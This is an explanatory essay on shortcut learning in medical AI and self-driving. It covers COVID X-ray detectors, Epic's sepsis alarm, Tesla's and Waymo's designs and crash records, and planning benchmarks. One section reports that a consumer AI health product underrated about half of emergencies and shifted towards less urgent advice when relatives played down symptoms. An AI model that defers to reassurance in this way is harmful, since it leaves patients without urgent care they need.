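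Two years later, developers rushed to build detectors for COVID-19. In many of their datasets, all the images of infected patients came from one source and all the others from another, so a model could score perfectly by recognising the source. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington trained models in the same way. The university's computer science department reported that the models' accuracy fell by half on images from outside hospitals (Allen School, 2021). Maps of the areas that most influenced the models highlighted text markers and the corners of the images, as well as the lungs. The models also responded to patients' positioning.

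The team expected a second dataset, from a single region, to have fewer shortcuts, but models trained on it lost about as much accuracy when tested elsewhere as models trained on the first. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, so the result did not depend on one unlucky training run.

DeGrave thought that hospitals rarely or never used such detectors to treat patients, since a laboratory test was available. The team recommended examining what models rely on across many images, because a shortcut may not be visible in a handful. The same laboratory published a training method that lets experts build in knowledge by influencing which inputs a model relies on, without specifying the decision itself.

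### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hundreds of American hospitals used a faulty model to warn doctors early of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, built the model and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

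The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. He thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was mistaken.

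*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on doctors' actions, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The study calculated the AUROC from the model's scores up to three different points in the stay.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
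| Until the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

Epic's sepsis model did no better than guessing before doctors suspected sepsis. Signs of suspicion, such as orders for antibiotics, fluids or certain blood tests, came before the formal criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases. The model's poor early performance may partly reflect how little information a record contains early in a stay. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's that hospitals with different ways of working had published evidence that the model benefited patients.

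The model was a form of logistic regression, so simple models can learn shortcuts too. Its weights were readable in principle, but Epic owned them, and the hospitals had no practical way to inspect and edit them as Caruana's experts could.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that replaced the regression with a more flexible set of decision trees, adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, and allowed each hospital to train the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Counting only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis lowered the new model's AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Since Epic changed several things at once, the study can't show which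 change helped most.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At those thresholds, 74% to 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, four years after the first Michigan study.

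### Emergency advice from general models

A general model's training text probably covers the danger of asthma, but the model can still respond to the wrong part of a case. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health product on 60 doctor-written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or what relatives said.

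In this test, the product handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly but underrated about half of all emergencies, including impending respiratory failure. OpenAI objected that one scenario produced most of those errors, but this matters less for the effect of wording, because the researchers could compare versions of the same case. When family or friends played down the symptoms of a borderline case, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, about 38% would change when symptoms were played down, though the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 66%.

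Some answers contradicted themselves. Digital Health Insights reports that an answer could describe a dangerous finding in its explanation yet recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The product also displayed messages offering help in a suicidal crisis more often when patients mentioned no specific method than when they named one. A psychiatrist would expect the opposite, so this is a clear case for having an expert specify the direction of an effect.

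Newer models may do better. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are far below ChatGPT Health's, but the cases were different. Each model also gave only 50 answers on high-risk cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 2% to 19%.

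Making a model more consistent does not remove this kind of error. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a general model on Japanese symptom descriptions. Reducing the randomness in the model's answers made them more reproducible, but the model still underrated urgent cases. Averaging its answers over many wordings would not help either if most wordings led to the same mistake.

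### Right choice, wrong probability

A doctor might hope to catch bad recommendations by checking how confident the model is. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how far to trust that confidence. It studies a new type of general model that reads a situation and a list of options, then gives each option a probability in a single step, without writing text. Its benchmark, published in October 2026, has 11,257 questions from ten fields.

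These decision models did best when the input contained all the evidence they needed. On long documents, two of them beat every language model tested. In medicine, finance and law, where the answer often depends on knowledge that the question leaves out, the best decision model was three to six percentage points behind the best language model. A patient's file leaves out such knowledge if it mentions Marfan syndrome but not the danger to the aorta.

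The researchers also gave Jev, a leading decision model, 100 problems, each with four options whose true probabilities could be calculated. Jev chose the most likely option every time, but it gave that option an average probability of 89%, when the true average was 36%.

On the main benchmark, however, Jev's confidence matched its accuracy better than that of any language model tested. Both results can be true because most benchmark questions have one definite answer, and high confidence is justified when a model is usually right. In the calculated problems, even the most likely option was usually wrong. Decisions about chest pain are uncertain in the same way, so a model with this fault could report a true 5% risk as 1%, and a hospital that discharges patients below a 2% risk would send the patient home.

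Language models that reasoned before answering got the probabilities almost exactly right, but the problems stated all the numbers they needed, which a doctor's notes rarely do.

### Which errors each remedy catches

The same remedy can correct one shortcut and miss another.

| Remedy | Asthma appears to lower risk | X-ray model recognises the hospital | Sepsis score follows the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
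| Experts edit a term or fix its direction | An edit corrects it once someone notices it | No help, because a pixel has no known direction | Little help, because antibiotics really do suggest infection |
| Developers remove suspect inputs | The risk stays too low | Little help, because most of the image reveals the hospital | Helps if they remove every sign of suspicion |
| Researchers test at new hospitals | Missed wherever asthma gets the same care | Caught | Missed unless they stop counting before treatment |
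| The hospital monitors results after release | Caught, but only after patients come to harm | Caught if someone confirms the diagnoses | Easily missed, because doctors respond to the alerts |

Testing a model at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a tube in the chest. A model could learn to detect the tube and pass the test at every hospital, then miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet. The test therefore has to use patients at the same stage of care as those the model will assess. A model can also learn a shortcut when it is trained and tested at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different X-ray machines, and a network could tell their images apart every time.

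Monitoring can be slow, and patients can die before it detects an error. Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 10% risk at home. A hospital that followed a faulty model and sent them home would need to track about 185 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, about nine more patients would have died than if the hospital had admitted them all. Monitoring is a useful backup for errors nobody foresaw, but a poor substitute for asking doctors about asthma beforehand.

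A general model has no asthma graph for experts to redraw. A hospital can instead submit the same case twice, with one fact changed, and check whether the recommendation moves in the direction experts expect. For instance, it could add asthma to a pneumonia case or remove a relative's reassurance. If removing the reassurance makes the advice more urgent, a separate program could always use the more urgent answer. This would constrain the direction of the effect without altering the model, but only for the facts that somebody thought to test.

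### Would more data remove the shortcuts?

Supporters of general models reply that shortcuts come from narrow data. A model trained on data from a thousand hospitals gains little from recognising one of them, and a model also trained on the medical literature has another source of information about asthma.

Some of the evidence supports them. Zech and colleagues' network trained on two hospitals scored well below its own test result in Indiana, but its 0.815 still beat the networks trained on one hospital each, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Few Indiana patients had pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. Epic's second model is also more flexible than the first, and it does better.

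The five training groups were the same size and came from the same two hospitals, yet the results in Indiana ranged from 0.641 to 0.732. The results depended on whether the hospital predicted the disease. Adding hospitals helps if it weakens that link, but if each new hospital has its own pneumonia rate and its own markers, a large enough network can learn them all. Janizek adds that the usual statistical corrections fail when every infected patient comes from one source and every healthy one from another.

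Lukas also uses a simulation to argue for simple models, but it shows that misleading inputs do harm, not that size does, because it makes a model "larger" by giving it more misleading inputs. Lukas's review of published studies offers a better example. A complex model for predicting readmission to psychiatric hospitals beat a simpler one on held-out data, but it had learned from the times when nurses recorded medication, which varied with their shifts.

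The asthma error is the hardest to fix with more data. If every hospital treats pneumonia patients with asthma intensively, a million more records will only strengthen the model's association between asthma and lower risk. Correcting it would require records of similar patients who did not receive that care, and collecting them would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes. A general model's training on medical textbooks could fill the gap if the model gives the textbooks more weight than the records. Until a hospital has tested that, it has good reason to require a doctor's approval for any decision by the model to send home a pneumonia patient with asthma.

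## What the driving record shows about the two designs

Tesla and Waymo run self-driving taxis with different designs. Tesla relies on a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. Waymo, a sister company of Google, also uses large learned models, but a separate layer checks every path they propose. Both companies must report crashes to the US government, and their cars share the same streets in Austin, Texas. But their records can't show which design is safer, because the two fleets differ in almost everything else.

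### Tesla's single network

Until 2024, Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving, contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Version 12 replaced them with one network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. This kind of network first learns to copy recordings of good human drivers, which makes it competent in ordinary traffic but weak in situations the recordings rarely include. Developers then train it on difficult cases from the fleet and simulation, and reward it for wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions. People choose those rewards, so even this design has some expert structure in its training objective.

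Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the company's reasons for its design in a post that *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces. He argues that human values are very hard to write down as code and easier to learn from data. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he illustrated the subtle judgements involved with examples from real driving, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane.

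Elluswamy also thinks nobody can draw clean boundaries between seeing, predicting and planning. One stage of a pipeline may discard a detail that the next stage needs, as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. A network trained as a whole can learn to keep such details.

The drawback is that the network receives so much input that it can easily learn spurious correlations. By Elluswamy's figures, it must turn about two billion pieces of information (30 seconds of video, plus sound, motion and route data) into just a steering command and an acceleration. He lists interpretability and safety guarantees among the main difficulties of the approach.

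### Waymo's learned models and separate checks

Waymo is no longer the rule-based alternative that people often describe. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser scanners). A language model trained with Google's Gemini helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, the language model can prompt the car to turn round. The system then predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Waymo can train the whole system together.

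The main difference from Tesla's published design is that Waymo's model also produces a structured description of the scene, including the objects around the car and the layout of the road. Software can use this description to check a proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that a separate layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. The car also uses detailed maps as a source of information, much like a sensor.

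According to the same post, the company moved to fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what matters. This is consistent with Sutton's argument. The two companies therefore disagree much less about learning than about what should be built around the learned models.

Waymo's arrangement is close to the run-time assurance that protects F-16 pilots, but the fighter's fallback is simple enough for engineers to verify, whereas Waymo describes its checking layer as AI-based. Waymo's layer also seems to depend partly on the system it checks. According to the 2025 post, the component that generates paths also produces signals for validating them, so the layer and the system could share errors, as in GM's design. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not explain how much of its information comes from other sources.

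### The "false summit"

In an August 2026 post, Waymo argues that developers cannot safely reach full autonomy just by improving a driver-assistance system, and calls that route a "false summit". A human supervisor may resolve a difficult situation before anyone learns how the car would have handled it. Waymo also warns that "You can't build trust with a black box". The post never names Tesla, but *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) interprets it as a rebuke of Tesla's strategy. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot press refresh (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

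The point about supervision is sound, but it is a reason to collect driverless miles, which a single network can do as well as a structured system. Tesla has done so with a single network since January 2026.

Tesla does not seem to have answered the post directly. Elluswamy had argued the opposite in July, after Tesla's driverless taxis had covered 380,000 miles without what the company called a notable incident. He told critics that this proved cameras were enough, without "the entire kitchen sink", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. It was too early to conclude that, because if human drivers have about three injury crashes per million miles, they have a one-in-three chance of covering 380,000 miles without any.

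### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Fortune reported in November that, in Waymo's analysis of those miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports the same reduction for the 220 million miles to the end of March, and 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. It compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts crashes regardless of fault.

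The company did the analysis itself, but the result has been steady, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the reduction was 80% at 127 million miles. There is too little data to compare deaths reliably. Americans die on the roads at a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

Some failures hardly show up in these figures. In November 2025 the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year. At least five of those cases came after the company had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall the next month.

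The other failure involved freeway construction. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones six times, and in May, Waymo cars in San Francisco drove seven times between cones that closed a lane. *As AI enters the real world, it's going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026) takes these counts from Road & Track and reports a recall of about 4,000 cars. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

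A programmer could write a one-line rule to stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, and another to stay off a closed road. Waymo has not made clear why its checks did not stop the cars from breaking these rules. The cars may have failed to recognise the sign or the closure, in which case a check that depends on the same perception would not detect the error. Road agencies plan many closures in advance, so Waymo could add those to its maps as hard limits and rely less on the cars to recognise cones.

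### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its taxis on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September, over nearly two million miles. Another 19 happened with a monitor in the car. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers part of the earlier service with monitors, so its count is weak evidence about driverless cars.

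The 24 crashes include some that Tesla could hardly have prevented. EVWire describes two from June in which another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. In five crashes, two of them before January, a remote operator was driving. In at least four of those five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged. Motorhead found no crash like this in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

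Tesla published its first safety report on the service in October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary, gives a distance of 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles), with no injuries or airbag deployments. According to the same summary, human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. The claim of no injuries is not quite consistent with the federal reports. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September, in which a driverless Tesla hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later said they had sought medical care.

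The result is encouraging whether the true number of injury crashes is zero or one. Over a distance in which human drivers would have nine, a fleet with Waymo's 82% reduction would average 1.6. But a fleet with half as many as human drivers would still have a 6% chance of recording one or none. The driverless miles are too few to distinguish between these two rates, and the service closes between midnight and 6 a.m., when human drivers are more often drunk or tired. On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised miles.

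The Cybercab, a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, started commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car, not how well it drives (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless taxi work, at about 8 km/h or less. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard.

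### Supervised driving is a different test

Tesla owners use a version of the same software but must watch the road and take over when necessary. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. In October 2025, the road safety agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

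These counts are not comparable with those for the taxis, because they come from millions of cars and depend on both the software and the person supervising it. An alert driver prevents crashes that an inattentive one may let the network cause.

Tesla argues that supervised driving is safer than manual driving, and considers comparisons within its own fleet the most direct evidence. These comparisons use the same cars and recording equipment, but drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they may prefer easier roads or better weather. Separating highway from city driving only partly corrects for this. Even a perfectly fair comparison would measure a person and a network together, so it wouldn't show how safe the network is alone, as in a driverless taxi.

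### Why the two fleets cannot settle it

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Road maps | Detailed maps of the area | Navigation maps |
| Checks on the planned path | Separate layer | None described in its account of the single network |
| Remote staff | No crash report describes one driving | Sometimes drive the car |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | About 3.1 million by mid-October 2026 |
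| Main locations | Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area | Texas and Florida |
| Published mileage | Quarterly, about three months late | Weekly |

If Waymo turns out to be safer, the reason could be lidar, which measures distance directly and works in the dark. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that Waymo's sensors can detect pedestrians and cars that human drivers might struggle to see. The maps, the choice of routes or fifteen years of practice could also explain the difference. A camera-only car could have a checking layer, and a single network could take lidar as an input, so we cannot tell from the crash totals which part matters.

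Tesla's record is also hard to interpret because, as Fortune reported in February, the company was withholding descriptions of its crashes from federal reports as confidential business information. Outsiders therefore could not judge what had caused the crashes. In October, Elon Musk claimed that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest," but he based this on mileage, comparing Tesla's best week in Austin (438,000 miles) with Waymo's average there in the spring (406,000).

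Operating in the same city does remove some of the differences between the fleets. Suppose one fleet has an injury crash every two million miles and the other has them twice as often. Each would need to drive about 45 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about two years in Austin at those rates. The result would show which company's service was safer but would not identify the cause.

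### A benchmark that changes only the planner

A simulation can change only the planner, the part that chooses the car's path, and hold everything else constant. The most widely used test of this kind, nuPlan, uses about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. A planner takes over a car for 15 seconds and earns up to 100 points for making progress comfortably and legally without causing a collision. In one version of the test, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, and in the second, they react to the planner's car according to a simple car-following formula.

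*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares PDM-Closed, a planner that uses only rules, with learned planners. PDM-Closed follows the centre of its lane and combines five speeds with three sideways positions to produce 15 possible paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, scores it and takes the best one. The planner scored about 93 with recorded traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored in the low seventies.

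The learned planners were better at predicting where the human driver had gone. A network trained for that prediction scored 86 on it, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, but the network scored only about 50 when it had to drive. Small errors lead a network that imitates human drivers into positions that don't appear in the recordings of those drivers. Both companies now train with simulated driving, partly for this reason.

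Learned planners have since caught up. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. They tested it alone and with an added step that creates slightly shifted versions of its path and chooses among them using PDM-Closed's scoring rules.

| Planner | Standard set, recorded traffic | Standard set, reactive traffic | Hard set, recorded traffic | Hard set, reactive traffic |
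|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion planner with scoring rules (hybrid) | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |

The hybrid beat the rules everywhere, but by only 0.8 to 1.5 points on the standard set. Repeating the human driver's movements scores 93.5 on that set with recorded traffic, so there is little room for improvement. The gap is 7 to 14 points on the hard set, but that set is unfair to PDM-Closed because it contains only the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100 tested, in which PDM-Closed did worst.

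The network without the scoring rules lost to PDM-Closed in three of the four tests. Other learned planners have done better by practising in simulation. *CaRL* (2025), by Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, reports scores of 91.3 and 90.6 on the standard set for a network trained by trial and error. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by a team at Apple, reports that a network beat the previous best result on nuPlan after driving 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, without any human driving data. People still wrote the rewards that taught it to avoid collisions.

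So a planner no longer needs hand-written driving rules to do well on nuPlan, although adding them to the diffusion planner clearly helped. The benchmark's limits matter for taxis. It gives every planner the exact positions of nearby cars and pedestrians, which removes the perception errors behind many real failures. It also mostly tests ordinary traffic. In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues added crash sites, jaywalkers and other rare situations to nuPlan scenes, and neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could handle them safely.

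### An experiment on real roads

To find out whether separate checks make a learned driver safer, a company would have to vary the checks and keep the cars, sensors, maps, routes and remote staff the same. Companies keep adding new checks, and they could install each one in a random half of their cars first, much as the Dutch hospitals adopted the HEART score in random order. This would avoid switching off a working check in half the fleet, which would be hard to defend. An outside group would then count the crashes without knowing which cars had the new check.

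The size of the fleet limits what such a trial can detect. If the cars have one injury crash every two million miles and the new check prevents half of them, the trial needs about 180 million miles in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the 3.9 million miles a week Waymo drove in spring 2026, that would take about eleven months. If the check prevented a quarter of injury crashes, confirming the effect would take more than four years, and by then the company would have replaced the network several times.

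The trial should therefore also count more common events, such as stopping hard unnecessarily, passing school buses illegally and entering closed roads. To test the larger difference between the designs, a company would have to train a single network and a structured system on the same data, then assign them at random to identical cars. Neither Tesla nor Waymo has published such a trial.
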